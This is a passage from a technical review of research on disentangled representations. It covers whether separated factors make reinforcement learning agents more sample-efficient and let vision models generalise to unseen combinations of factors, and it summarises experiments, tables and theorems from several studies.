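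A more basic limitation is that neither the WReN nor the Transformer is biased toward rules that use few numbers, and the task requires all the factors, since any of them might be the constant one in a puzzle. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that alignment saves few or no examples. A learner that favors sparse rules might behave quite differently on a task that depends on two factors out of a hundred, as it did in the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues. Nai and colleagues note that they tested mainly one type of task and hope that the findings extend to others.

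None of the three studies rotated a trained code and trained the same learner on both the original and rotated versions. That experiment would keep the code's information, its length and what can be linearly decoded from it the same, and it would take much less compute than training hundreds of encoders.

### Rotating an agent's goals

Sample efficiency matters in reinforcement learning because the agent's examples are its own interactions with the environment, which are slow and expensive to collect on a physical robot. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) present disentanglement as one property of a good representation for reinforcement learning agents. They credit a related property, sparsity (few active features at a time), with reducing overfitting and making it easier to see which features drive the agent's decisions.

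Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Policy Learning Is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, ran the rotation test that the puzzle studies lack. A simulated robot arm had to move its gripper to a target point, or pick up an object and place it there. The goal was the target's *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates. One agent had a single policy and learned from failed attempts by treating the place it had reached as if it had been the goal. Another had an upper policy that set intermediate goals for a lower one.

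Dwiel and colleagues rotated two of the goal axes by 45 degrees, so that two of the three numbers each mixed two coordinates. Neither agent learned more slowly on either task. The researchers ran each combination of agent and goal space 100 times on the reaching task and 20 times on the other, so they probably would have noticed a large effect. The two-level agent normally settled on a good policy after 10 rounds of training, but when they added a fourth number that was always zero, it had not done so after 100. The single-level agent was unaffected. Dwiel and colleagues suspect that the upper policy could not learn which small part of the enlarged goal space was achievable.

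This experiment isolates alignment better than any of the others here, but alignment was unlikely to affect performance on its task. An attempt succeeded if the arm or object ended up within a fixed distance of the target, and rotating the coordinates doesn't change distances. All three coordinates were relevant, so there was no sparse rule to find. Unlike colour and size, the two horizontal directions are also arbitrary, since any other perpendicular pair would describe a position equally well. A fairer test would use a task that depends on one coordinate, such as lifting an object to a certain height anywhere on the table, and a learner that can exploit this. The researchers also supplied exact coordinates, with optional noise, instead of using a code learned from images.

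In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) did use learned codes. They trained 240 VAEs, half of them with weak supervision that encourages disentanglement, on images of a robot finger and a cube. They trained 11,520 policies on the frozen codes to reach for the cube or push it to a goal. Nearly every policy learned its task, and every reaching policy scored almost perfectly, which left little room for alignment to improve the final result. The study mainly tested how the policies handled changes such as new cube colours. Better-separated codes were weakly associated with higher reward on colours that the encoder had seen in training but the policy had not. As in the puzzle study, the association disappeared after the researchers adjusted for informativeness.

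*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) gives a likely reason for the null results: the policies were ordinary multilayer networks with no built-in tendency to exploit disentanglement. This explanation agrees with the theory of sparse learners, and it means that null results from such policies are weak evidence about agents designed to use separate factors.

### Agents designed around separated factors

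More recent work on agents reports positive results. In these studies, however, alignment changes together with other parts of the system.

*Disentangled World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DisWM, a system for training world models, which are networks that learn to predict what will happen next so that an agent can practise on the predictions. DisWM first trains a video predictor on recordings of simulated robots with distracting colour changes, using a β-VAE-style penalty to push the video code towards independent normal distributions. It then trains further on a new task, keeping the agent's code close to the video predictor's and applying the same kind of penalty.

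After pretraining on video of a simple reaching task, DisWM earned an average return of 817 on a simulated cheetah running task, compared with 662 for DreamerV3 and 510 for TD-MPC2, two strong agents of this general kind. On a humanoid walking task, it earned 147, compared with 12 for DreamerV3. DisWM also learned faster than several other baselines, including two that were also pretrained on video. The agent learned the cheetah task more slowly when Wang and colleagues removed the disentanglement penalty from both stages.

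Only this last comparison bears on separation. It shows that the penalty helped, but not that aligned axes did, because the penalty also limits how much information the code can hold. In videos with distracting colours, that limit could help by itself if it leads the encoder to discard irrelevant detail. The weight on the penalty was 0.015, while a β-VAE by definition uses a weight above 1, but these numbers are hard to compare because the training objectives differ. Wang and colleagues show images in which changing one number appears to change one attribute, but they report no disentanglement score, so readers can't tell how much removing the penalty changed the alignment. The learning curves also don't count the pretraining videos, a million frames recorded from other agents as they learned their tasks.

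*CausalDreamer* (2026) uses a different kind of separation. It takes a pretrained world model and learns a code that sorts features into four groups of numbers, according to whether the agent can control a feature and whether the feature affects the reward. For a household robot, the position of its gripper might be controllable and relevant, while a television in the background would be neither. Rotating the numbers within one group would leave the four groups separate. If such a model learns from fewer examples, the reason may be that it separates relevant from irrelevant information, which doesn't require each number to hold one factor.

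Disentanglement has a clearer role in *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots. *SLAC* first learns a short code for actions in simulation, and a decoder turns this code into movements. Training encourages the code to be disentangled, so that different parts of it affect different parts of the reward. When the robot later learns a task, the method estimates an action's value in pieces, each of which uses only the part of the code that matters for one reward term. Removing the disentanglement constraint made learning significantly slower, both for a mobile robot that handles objects and for a group of robots.

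Removing the separated action code in that experiment also removed the piecewise value estimate, because every term of the reward then depended on the whole code. The slower learning therefore reflects the loss of both. This is not really a flaw, since according to the theory the saving in examples comes from combining the two. Still, it would be informative to keep the separated code and switch off only the piecewise estimate. If learning slowed just as much, the separated code would have no value for an ordinary learner.

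The work by Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues on independently controllable factors supplies only half of such a combination. Older reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from far fewer examples when each part of the environment depends on only a few others, but someone has to list the parts in advance. The new method aims to learn that list from pixels. Its evaluation measures alignment by checking how well single numbers in the code predict single factors.

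Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues did not train an agent to solve tasks with the recovered factors, so the evidence for the promised saving in examples still comes from factors that people specified by hand. In the hardest of their grid worlds, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the single number that best matched each factor explained on average 57% of its variance. Part of the shortfall comes from factors outside the agent's control, such as the door's position. An algorithm that assumes it has the correct factors would have to work with these imperfect ones, and the errors in them could use up some of the examples that separating the factors was meant to save.

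## Whether separated factors let a model handle new combinations

The experiments so far measured how many examples a learner needs. Compositional generalisation is the ability to correctly handle combinations of familiar factor values that never occurred together in training. Higgins and colleagues expected a model with a separated code to have this ability, which would save a great deal of data. Ten factors with ten values each make ten billion combinations but have only 100 values between them, so a model that learned the values separately would need to see very few of the combinations.

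### How the benchmarks withhold combinations

On image sets such as dSprites and 3DShapes, an experimenter removes some combinations of factors, trains a model on the rest, and compares its output for the missing combinations with the correct answer. The difficulty depends on which combinations the experimenter removes. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, distinguished three grades of difficulty, shown here with their splits of dSprites.

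| Grade | Withheld images | Related images still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Single missing cell | small ellipses in one corner, within one range of rotations | ellipses in that corner at other sizes and rotations |
| Missing block | all squares in the right half | squares in the left half, other shapes in the right half |
| Extrapolation | all shapes in the right half | none in the right half |

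For the single-cell test, Montero and colleagues divided the range of each of the five factors into three bins and withheld one of the 243 resulting cells. A model can pass this test by similarity alone, because the withheld ellipses closely resemble others in the training set. Success on the missing block, which contains a sixth of all images, is better evidence that a model combines what it has learned about squares with what it has learned about positions. Extrapolation requires values outside the training range, so it isn't really a test of recombination, and they doubted that even a compositional code would be enough for it.

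Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) turn these grades into a scale in a later benchmark, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. Each test image shares at least *c* factor values with the most similar training image. Suppose the factors are size, shape and colour, and the test object is a small blue cube. With *c* = 2, the training set contains objects that differ from it in one factor, such as a large blue cube. With *c* = 1, the closest training object may share only its colour. With *c* = 0, the test is extrapolation. They trained more than 5,000 vision models on labelled images, keeping the amount and variety of training data the same for every *c*. No model could extrapolate, almost all were perfect on familiar combinations, and accuracy between these extremes mostly rose with *c*. Two studies of "new combinations" can therefore disagree because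 their test images differ in how closely they resemble the training set.

Benchmarks also use different tasks. In reconstruction, an encoder and a decoder together reproduce a withheld image. In factor prediction, an encoder and a small readout network predict the factor values of a withheld image. In generation, a decoder produces an image from given factor values, without an encoder.

### Reconstruction from more and less separated codes

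Montero and colleagues tested reconstruction on dSprites and 3DShapes. They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs with β of 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs with three penalty strengths, with three random seeds each, and reported the runs with the most disentangled codes. Since none of these codes was perfectly disentangled, they also trained a decoder on the true factor values.

All the models reconstructed the single missing cell. On both image sets, they all failed on the missing block and on extrapolation, and the degree of disentanglement made no difference. The decoder with perfect inputs had a lower average error than the others on the withheld images, but it still did not draw the missing combination. For example, when the 3DShapes training set lacked oblong objects with hues in the upper half of the range, the models drew either a different shape or a different hue.

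However, the models failed in different ways. Given a square on the right, models with entangled codes tended to draw a vague blob in the correct place. Models with more disentangled codes drew a sharper but wrong object, the most similar shape they had seen at that position. This also matters for editing. Someone who raises the number for horizontal position in a square's code would expect the square to move right, but past the middle of the image it could turn into another shape.

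Montero and colleagues also designed a task that explicitly requires a model to recombine factors, which reconstruction does not. The model receives two images and an instruction naming one factor, and must redraw the first image with that factor's value taken from the second. If the first shows a small heart, the second a large square and the instruction is "shape", the answer is a small square. Training on this task produced highly disentangled codes, with scores between 0.71 and 0.96, without any extra penalty. The models handled a single withheld cell, with a lower loss on the test images than on the training images (13.7 against 36.6), but still failed on the harder grades. The test loss was about seven times the training loss with a block withheld (346 against 50) and about 600 times in extrapolation.

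### Encoders that misplace unseen combinations

A model may fail to reconstruct an unseen image because the encoder gives it the wrong code, or because the decoder can't draw the image from the right code. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the codes. They used the same image-editing task to obtain codes with alignment scores typically above 0.95, and withheld blocks of combinations, such as squares on the right side of the image in dSprites and pill-shaped objects with blue or purple hues in 3DShapes.

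When the codes for the two factors were plotted against each other, the encoder had shifted the withheld combinations away from the empty region where they belonged and towards regions that training images already occupied. The shift was clear on dSprites and 3DShapes and milder on MPI3D, which shows a robotic arm. Encoders trained with labels to output the true factor values, a test meant to rule out the decoder's influence, made the same errors. In another test, a new encoder was trained without the withheld combinations and paired with a frozen decoder from a model trained on all the images. The decoder could draw every combination correctly, but the encoder still failed.

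Which factors the experimenter combined mattered as much as how many combinations were missing. When the experimenter withheld a block of floor and wall colour pairings from 3DShapes, the models reconstructed the unseen rooms correctly and gave them the right codes. They also succeeded on MPI3D when the withheld block paired object shapes with a background colour. In these cases, each factor controls its own pixels, so the model can learn two separate mappings. Shape and position, by contrast, jointly determine whether a given pixel is white or black, and Montero and colleagues call such factors interacting. Neither a model with separate discrete codes for factors like shape nor one with a more flexible geometry solved the interacting case.

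One of their experiments complicates this account. With the Spatial Broadcast Decoder, which receives the coordinates of every pixel alongside the code, a model trained on images of a single circle gave correct codes to circles in the middle of the image, where it had never seen any. Horizontal and vertical position interact too, since both determine which pixels the circle covers. The model no longer generalized when the images contained triangles and squares and the training set lacked only squares in the middle. Interaction does not always prevent generalization, but in these experiments unseen pairings of shape with another factor of the same object were consistently hard.

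Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, reached similar results on factor prediction with a much wider range of models. They compared 17 approaches across more than 2,000 trained models, including β-VAE, methods that learn from pairs of related images, networks trained directly on labels, and networks pretrained on large photograph collections. For the disentanglement methods, they froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict the factors from its code.

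Their composition split is severe. On dSprites, the training set contains only images with one of a few extreme values for at least one of horizontal position, vertical position and rotation, which is about a quarter of all images. The model sees every position and every rotation, but never a shape with non-extreme values for all three. The table gives the R² of the predictions for four of the approaches on a random split and on the composition split. An R² of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. PCL learns from pairs of images, and CoordConv is a convolutional network (a standard image network) that also takes pixel coordinates as input.

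| Approach | dSprites: random / composition | 3DShapes: random / composition | MPI3D: random / composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.78 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.79 / −0.06 |
| PCL | 0.87 / 0.27 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.11 |
| Convolutional network | 0.82 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.35 |
| CoordConv | 0.95 / 0.68 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.28 |

The near-perfect results on 3DShapes fit the account of interacting factors, because the withheld combinations involved colours and camera angle but not object shape, and the floor, wall and object are always in much the same place. On dSprites, part of the error arises because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. When Schott and colleagues removed this ambiguity, the convolutional network scored 1.00 on the random split and 0.53 on the composition split, while CoordConv scored 0.99 on the composition split. CoordConv, like the decoder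 that solved the circle task, has access to pixel coordinates, but on MPI3D it did no better than the ordinary convolutional network.

When extrapolating, all the models tended to predict values within the training range, closer to the training average than the true values were. If only one factor was outside its training range, they usually still predicted the others accurately.

Across the disentanglement methods, the DCI disentanglement score correlated with performance (0.63), although the strength of the correlation varied with the data set and the split. Schott and colleagues computed the score on the codes of both training and test images, so an encoder that scrambles unseen images will score lower. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because the encoder's ability to generalise affects both measures. The disentanglement methods also did worse overall than networks trained directly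 on labels.

### Disentangled codes against emergent languages

In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) tested how well models handle new combinations when few labels are available, which comes closest to the original promise about downstream tasks. They trained encoders without labels on a random tenth of the images. They then froze the encoders, trained linear models on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled images from the same tenth, and measured how well these models predicted factors in the remaining images.

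Some encoders were β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs, which represent each image as ten numbers. The others used an emergent language, in which the encoder represents an image as a sequence of discrete symbols and the decoder reconstructs the image from that sequence. The sequences had at most ten symbols, drawn in the main comparison from a vocabulary of 256. No one assigns meanings to the symbols, but the hope is that training will produce a language in which parts of the sequence stand for parts of the scene.

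Raising β made the codes of dSprites images score higher on disentanglement but made the linear models worse on new combinations. The best setting was usually β = 0, which removes the penalty. Scores on the disentanglement metrics SAP, IRS, DCI and MIG had either no relation or a negative one to generalisation. The linear model often did better when attached to the wider layers before or after the ten-number code than to the code itself. The emergent-language models did best with few labels on dSprites, and on MPI3D their lead grew when Xu and colleagues halved the number of unlabelled images.

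The result counts against β as a practical tool, but it is weaker evidence about alignment, because a higher β also discards information and the layers on either side of the code are much wider than the code itself. The random split is fairly easy too. For each dSprites image in this experiment, 78 others differ from it in exactly one factor, and a random tenth of the images contains about eight of them on average. The test therefore measures performance on thinly sampled but nearby combinations, and does not show what would happen if a whole block of combinations were missing.

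Some evidence from emergent languages suggests that separation can help when it is complete. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) used the idea of disentanglement to measure whether each position in a message refers to one input element independently of the rest. Languages with this property were very likely to generalise, but languages without it also generalised if the training inputs were rich enough, so separation was not necessary. Xu and colleagues likewise found that topographic similarity, a standard measure of how compositional a language is, did not strongly predict success on new combinations.

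### A decoder that receives exact coordinates

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, removed the encoder to find out why a decoder fails with perfect inputs. The network must draw a single blurred spot, or bump, at a given position (*x*, *y*) in an image of, for example, 28 by 28 pixels. The training positions form a square ring, and the test positions fill the hole in the middle. In some experiments the missing region is a corner instead. The network is trained on every value of *x* and *y*, but not on the combinations used in the test.

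Liang and colleagues tried several ways of encoding the coordinates. In one, two numbers rise steadily with *x* and *y*. In another, *x* and *y* each have their own list of 28 numbers, with the highest values around the correct position. Every version is fully disentangled by construction, because separate input numbers carry *x* and *y*. Yet the networks failed over most of the missing region, including when the decoder was an ordinary multilayer network instead of a convolutional one.

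When asked for a bump at an unseen position such as (14, 14), the network drew several bumps at positions it had seen in training, some with the right *x* and others with the right *y*. The image was close to the sum of two outputs, one for the correct *x* with the average *y* input from training and one for the correct *y* with the average *x* input. The network had thus used the two coordinates independently, as a separated code allows, but it combined them as "this *x* or this *y*" when the task needed "this *x* and this *y*".

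To see what happened inside the network, Liang and colleagues measured how a small change in each coordinate altered the activations of each layer. If *g<sub>xx</sub>* and *g<sub>yy</sub>* are the squared sizes of the changes caused by *x* and by *y*, and *g<sub>xy</sub>* measures how far the two changes point in the same direction, their factorisation score is

1 − |*g<sub>xy</sub>*| / (*g<sub>xx</sub>* + *g<sub>yy</sub>*).

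The score is 1 when the changes are perpendicular and falls to a minimum of 0.5 as they overlap. It declined from layer to layer, so the network increasingly mixed the coordinates it had received separately. The layers also distorted the map of positions, especially in the missing region. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the training data, since the network has to turn a flat sheet of coordinates into a set of images with a hole in it, which warps the sheet.

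The decline was fairly gradual, however, and the measurements do not prove that mixing caused the failure. In another of their experiments, a network learned to draw a handwritten "4" at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. Its internal map of angles stayed smooth, yet for the missing angles it blended the remembered pictures from the two edges of the gap. A network can therefore memorise images and add them together without the warping.

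Two changes made the decoder succeed without altering the code. One was to the network, which gave each value of *x* and each value of *y* its own 28-by-28 grid of adjustable numbers, in the same layout as the output image. Liang and colleagues built every grid as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a column profile and a row profile, and added two penalties. An entropy penalty pushed each grid to rely on only a few of these patterns, and a variance penalty pushed the profiles to be constant along their length. The best grid for marking *x* = 14 is then a vertical stripe, uniform from top to bottom, which also crosses the region without training images. When they left out the penalties, the grids broke up in that region.

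The comparison of the penalties supports this. Without either penalty, the network had the lowest error on training positions and the highest on unseen ones. The entropy penalty alone slightly reduced the error on unseen positions. The variance penalty alone reduced it much more but raised the error on training positions. With both penalties, the network did best on unseen positions and kept the error on training positions low.

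For the other change, Liang and colleagues added images of vertical and horizontal stripes to the training data, each specifying only one coordinate. There are only 2*N* such stripes for an image with sides of *N* pixels. A network trained only on stripes drew a plus sign at unseen positions, with the stripes crossing in the right place. After they added a modest number of bumps from outside the missing region to the training data, it drew proper bumps inside the region as well. Early layers contained stripes, and later layers kept only the point where the stripes crossed.

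With bumps alone, the number of training examples needed to place 90% of bumps correctly grew roughly as *N*<sup>3</sup>. When the training set also included stripes, the number grew in proportion to *N*, with about 2*N* stripes and 7*N* bumps needed. Doubling the side of the image therefore multiplied the number of examples by about eight with bumps alone, but only by about two with stripes added. So a separated input can make learning much more efficient, but only if the network keeps the factors separate in the space where it has to combine them.

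It is less clear how far the remedy extends. One can draw "*x* = 14" as a stripe, but there is no obvious way to draw "on the right" without a shape or "square" without a position, and the earlier models failed on combinations of shape and position. Liang and colleagues present the bump task as a toy problem and leave the standard image sets to future work.

### What a compositional code can and cannot support

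Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, give a theory of which tasks kernel models can generalize to new combinations. Kernel models predict the answer for a new input with a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Very wide neural networks can behave like kernel models, as can a linear readout trained on fixed features. The theory assumes a compositionally structured code, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share. For example, a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square, and less similar to a blue square.

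Suppose objects vary in two factors, colour and size, and the model has never seen a large red object. Each training object shares its colour with the new one, or its size, or neither. Its similarity to the new object is therefore a constant, plus a fixed amount if the colours match, or the same amount if the sizes match. The model adds up the weighted similarities, so the total splits into a part that depends only on "red" and a part that depends only on "large". On a new pair, the model can only add a value for one factor to a value for the other, however complicated the function it learned on the training pairs. With more factors, it can also add values for any partial combinations that occurred in training.

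A model that scores a combination by adding one value for each part can handle some new combinations. If each colour and each size has a hidden price and the answer is the total, the model can in principle price any new object. But it cannot learn to tell whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another. The model should give high scores to the pairs (A, C) and (D, F) and low scores to (A, F) and (D, C). This is impossible, because both sets of pairs contain the same items in the same positions, so their scores must have the same total. If the model has not seen A and C together, it therefore cannot infer that they belong to the same group from the fact that A and B do and B and C do.

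The theory applies equally to aligned and rotated codes because these kernel models make the same predictions when the code is rotated. Their success or failure here depends on how the code arranges the inputs relative to one another, not on whether each number in the code represents a single factor.

Even on tasks that fit the additive form, Lippl and Stachenfeld found two ways to fail. They call one the memorisation leak. For training pairs, the model can use a value for the first factor, a value for the second, and a value for the specific pair. Standard training spreads the answer over all three, and the part stored under the specific pair is missing when a new pair arrives. For a family of addition tasks, they proved that the model's answers on new pairs are the correct ones multiplied by

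*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*),

where *S* is the share of the code's strength devoted to each single factor and *p* is the number of values of each factor that training paired with every value of the other. If *S* is 0.5, nothing is left for specific pairs, and *m* is 1. If *S* is 0.4 and *p* is 1, *m* is 0.67, so the model answers 4 when the correct total is 6. With *p* = 3, it answers about 5.1.

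The other failure is a shortcut. Suppose the answer is yes for warm colours in context 1 and yes for round shapes in context 2, and training withholds all cold round objects. Among the three remaining kinds of object, two out of three answers are yes in context 1, and two out of three are no in context 2. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training answers right from the context alone and memorise the rest. But for cold round objects, the correct answers are no in context 1 and yes in context 2, so the shortcut is always wrong. In the theory, a model scored either 0% or 100% on such a split, depending on details such as the network's depth and activation function. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to small design choices may explain why the literature is so divided about disentanglement.

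Both problems appeared in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision Transformers trained on pairs and triples of small images. On the addition tasks, the networks' answers for new pairs were compressed towards zero, though less so with larger training sets. On the hardest context split, the networks did worse than chance. These results match the theory qualitatively, but the theory does not cover networks that substantially change their internal features during training.

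The additive limit also accounts for much of the pattern in the image experiments, although Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test it on them. In a picture of a room, each floor pixel depends only on the floor colour and each wall pixel only on the wall colour, so a model can draw an unseen pairing by adding separate contributions. But whether a pixel belongs to a square on the right depends on shape and position together, so a model cannot draw the square by adding a shape contribution to a position contribution. The doubled bumps of Liang and colleagues are a sum of this kind.

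### Whether the tests judge codes or decoders

One objection to most of these experiments is that they attribute to the code failures that come from the components using it. A disentangled code only stores the factors separately, and the decoder has to draw an image from them. The experiments with exact inputs support this objection, because the decoders of Montero and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues failed even though their codes were perfect. When Schott and colleagues gave their readout network the true factors, it predicted them with an R² above 0.99 on every split, including extrapolation. The network only had to copy its input, but the result shows that a correct code is enough for a sufficiently simple use.

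Despite this objection, learned codes can still fail on new combinations, because an encoder first has to produce the codes from images. Montero and colleagues found that encoders misplaced unseen combinations even after training with the true factors as targets. Most of the prediction failures in Schott and colleagues' study must also come from the encoder, since the readout works when the codes are right. A disentanglement score describes the code only for the images used to compute it, so an encoder with an almost perfect score on its training images can still encode an unseen combination, such as a square on the right, as an ellipse.

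Some recent work builds recombination into the later layers instead of relying on the code alone. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, represent an object as a sum of bindings, each tying an attribute such as colour to a value such as red. Their attention layer can look up the value of one attribute and attach it to another object. They tested it on redrawing one object with a property of another, using factor codes from dSprites instead of images, and withheld combinations such as red squares. The layer had a lower error on the withheld combinations than an ordinary attention layer or a residual network, even when they added terms to the codes that mixed two factors. They compared only single layers. They also supplied the factors by hand, so the method still lacks an encoder that produces such codes from pixels.

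Camposampiero and colleagues train networks on pixels, using labels for the factors. Giving each factor its own network enforces separation most strongly, but it requires about 600% more parameters. Their Attribute Invariant Networks, which enforce separation less strongly, need only 16% more and improve accuracy by 23.43% over standard architectures. These networks separate the factors in their processing, and they can do so only if someone has named and labelled the factors in advance.

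## Which structure does predict success on new combinations

Alignment scores are poor predictors of how a model will handle new combinations, and decoders failed to draw unseen combinations even when their inputs were perfectly separated. Recent work has therefore turned to linear factoring, a looser property that aligned and rotated codes share. Its tests usually involve a simpler task than drawing, in which a readout must name the colour and shape of an object whose combination of the two never occurred in training.

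### Codes that add up

Suppose an encoder gives each object a two-number code that is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

| | square (0, 5) | circle (1, 2) | triangle (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red (4, 2) | (4, 7) | (5, 4) | (6, 1) |
| green (1, 1) | (1, 6) | (2, 3) | (3, 0) |
| blue (−2, 0) | (−2, 5) | (−1, 2) | (0, −1) |

Someone who knows the six vectors can work out the code of a blue triangle without having seen one, because (−2, 0) + (2, −1) = (0, −1).

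We can find the code of a red triangle without knowing the vectors, because changing a circle into a triangle adds (1, −3) to the code whatever the colour. The red triangle's code equals the code of a red circle, plus that of a green triangle, minus that of a green circle: (5, 4) + (3, 0) − (2, 3) = (6, 1).

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) use this kind of arithmetic in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* to prove that if a code is linearly factored, two training combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. With *n* colours and *n* shapes, this means each colour is paired with two shapes and each shape with two colours. In the table, training might include red squares, red circles, green circles, green triangles, blue triangles and blue squares, which leaves three combinations unseen.

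Averaging the codes of all images that show the same combination cancels out unlabelled factors such as position. Each average gives one equation, such as red + circle = (5, 4), for a total of 2*n* equations. Red and green both appear with the circle, green and blue with the triangle, and blue and red with the square. These overlaps link every colour to every shape, so subtracting equations gives the difference between any two colours or any two shapes, and these differences give the codes of the unseen combinations.

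A linear classifier can then separate colour from shape if no colour difference is a linear combination of shape differences. If red minus green equalled square minus circle, a red circle and a green square would have the same code.

The proof also includes the claim that the 2*n* equations determine the 2*n* vectors completely, which is not quite right, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves all the sums unchanged. This error does not affect the result, since the classifier needs only the sums and differences. However, the argument fails when each value appears in only one combination. If all red objects are square, all green ones round and all blue ones triangular, the images contain no evidence about which part of the code represents colour.

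### Variety of combinations against number of images

The proof assumes a linearly factored code. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh studied when an encoder learns one by training a standard image network, ResNet-50, on pictures with two labelled factors, such as coloured handwritten digits or computer-rendered animals against different backgrounds. They varied *n*, the number of values per factor, and *k*, the number of values of the other factor that each value is paired with in training. With *n* = 10 and *k* = 4, each digit appears in four of ten colours, and the test uses the other 60 pairings.

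With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar pairings and much worse on new ones. Accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%. In every data set, though, accuracy fell little for at least one factor, such as object hue in 3DShapes, where it fell by 17%.

More images of the same pairings hardly helped. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, accuracy on new pairings stayed 60–80% lower even after the researchers quadrupled the training set. That test is weaker than it looks, because each value had only one partner, so the two labels always occurred together and more images could not separate them. But extra images did not help on MPI3D either, where each value had two partners.

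More varied pairings did help. On the coloured digits, accuracy on new pairings was 66.0% when each digit came in four colours and 95.1% when it came in eight, with 60,000 training images in both cases. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases as the share of combinations in training rises. They measured linear factoring with R², here the share of variance in the codes explained by a sum of one vector per value.

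| Combinations in training | Factors readable from the code | Accuracy on new combinations | Linear factoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | less than 80% of the time | chance | none to speak of |
| 25–75% | about 100% of the time | 60–80% | emerging |
| over 75% | about 100% of the time | over 90% on most data sets | R² over 0.8 |

In the middle row, a linear readout trained on all combinations could recover both factors almost perfectly, so the code held the information in an accessible form. But the network's own readouts, trained on only some of the combinations, failed on many of the others. Informativeness explained most of the differences in the puzzle experiments, but here it was not enough to ensure success on new combinations.

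The evidence that linear factoring itself causes the success is weaker. Factoring and accuracy both rise with the variety of the training data, and the researchers did not vary factoring and data variety independently. They also chose the version of each network that was most accurate on the test combinations, so the reported accuracies are biased upward.

A readout needs only two combinations per value once the code is linearly factored, but networks trained from scratch became strongly factored only after they had seen more than three quarters of all combinations. Most of the reduction in training data would therefore have to come from using an encoder that someone else has already trained on varied data.

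Such encoders include DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Uselis and colleagues estimated factor vectors from two combinations per value, as in the proof, and used them to classify new combinations. With the best encoder for each data set, this method identified at least one of the two factors correctly more than 90% of the time. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. No encoder came close to perfect accuracy on both factors across all the data sets.

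Readouts trained in the ordinary way also improved as training covered more combinations. On a set of irregular shapes, increasing the share of combinations in training from 25% to 93% raised a linear readout's accuracy on new combinations from 68% to 86% with DINOv2 and from 61% to 76% with CLIP. At 93%, a small neural network in place of the linear readout reached 95% with DINOv2 and 84% with CLIP, so part of the useful structure in these codes is not linear. Even huge pretraining collections lack some of the variety. In LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web, most pairings of common adjectives and nouns, such as "melted apple", are rare or absent.

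### Why the factor directions should be perpendicular

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, reverse the question. They assume that a model succeeds on all combinations and work out what its code must look like. Success means meeting three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the code space makes the readouts name exactly that combination.
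- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations are right about all the others.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Divisibility requires a code to have at least as many numbers as there are factors, however many values each factor has. For example, three yes-or-no factors make eight combinations, but three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so a code of two numbers is too short.

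The main theorem concerns factors with two values and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. The permitted training sets are either all sets that contain one more than half of the combinations, or sets made of one combination plus every combination that differs from it in a single factor. With ten factors, these have 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations. Under either rule, the three requirements imply that the code is linearly factored and that changing one factor shifts the code in a direction perpendicular to the shift from changing any other.

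A slanted code shows why the right angles matter. Let red squares have the code (0, 1), red circles (2, 1), blue squares (1, 0) and blue circles (3, 0). This code is linearly factored, since going from square to circle always adds (2, 0) and from red to blue always adds (1, −1), but these changes are not perpendicular. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary midway between the closest points of the two classes.

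If the colour readout is trained on red squares, red circles and blue squares, the point nearest to the blue square on the line between the two red codes is (1, 1), so the boundary is horizontal, at a height of 0.5. The unseen blue circle lies below it, and the readout correctly classifies it as blue. If the readout is instead trained on blue squares, blue circles and red squares, the closest points are the two squares, so the boundary is diagonal, and the readout classifies a code as red only if its second number is larger than its first. It therefore wrongly classifies the unseen red circle, at (2, 1), as blue.

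If blue squares move to (0, 0) and blue circles to (2, 0), the four codes form a rectangle. The boundary is then at a height of 0.5 whichever three combinations the readout is trained on, and it always classifies the fourth correctly. The proof of the theorem generalises this. Stability requires all permitted training sets to give the same boundary, which is possible only if every change of colour is the same vector, at right angles to every change of shape.

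The converse also holds for two-valued factors. A linearly factored code with perpendicular directions meets the requirements for both kinds of training set.

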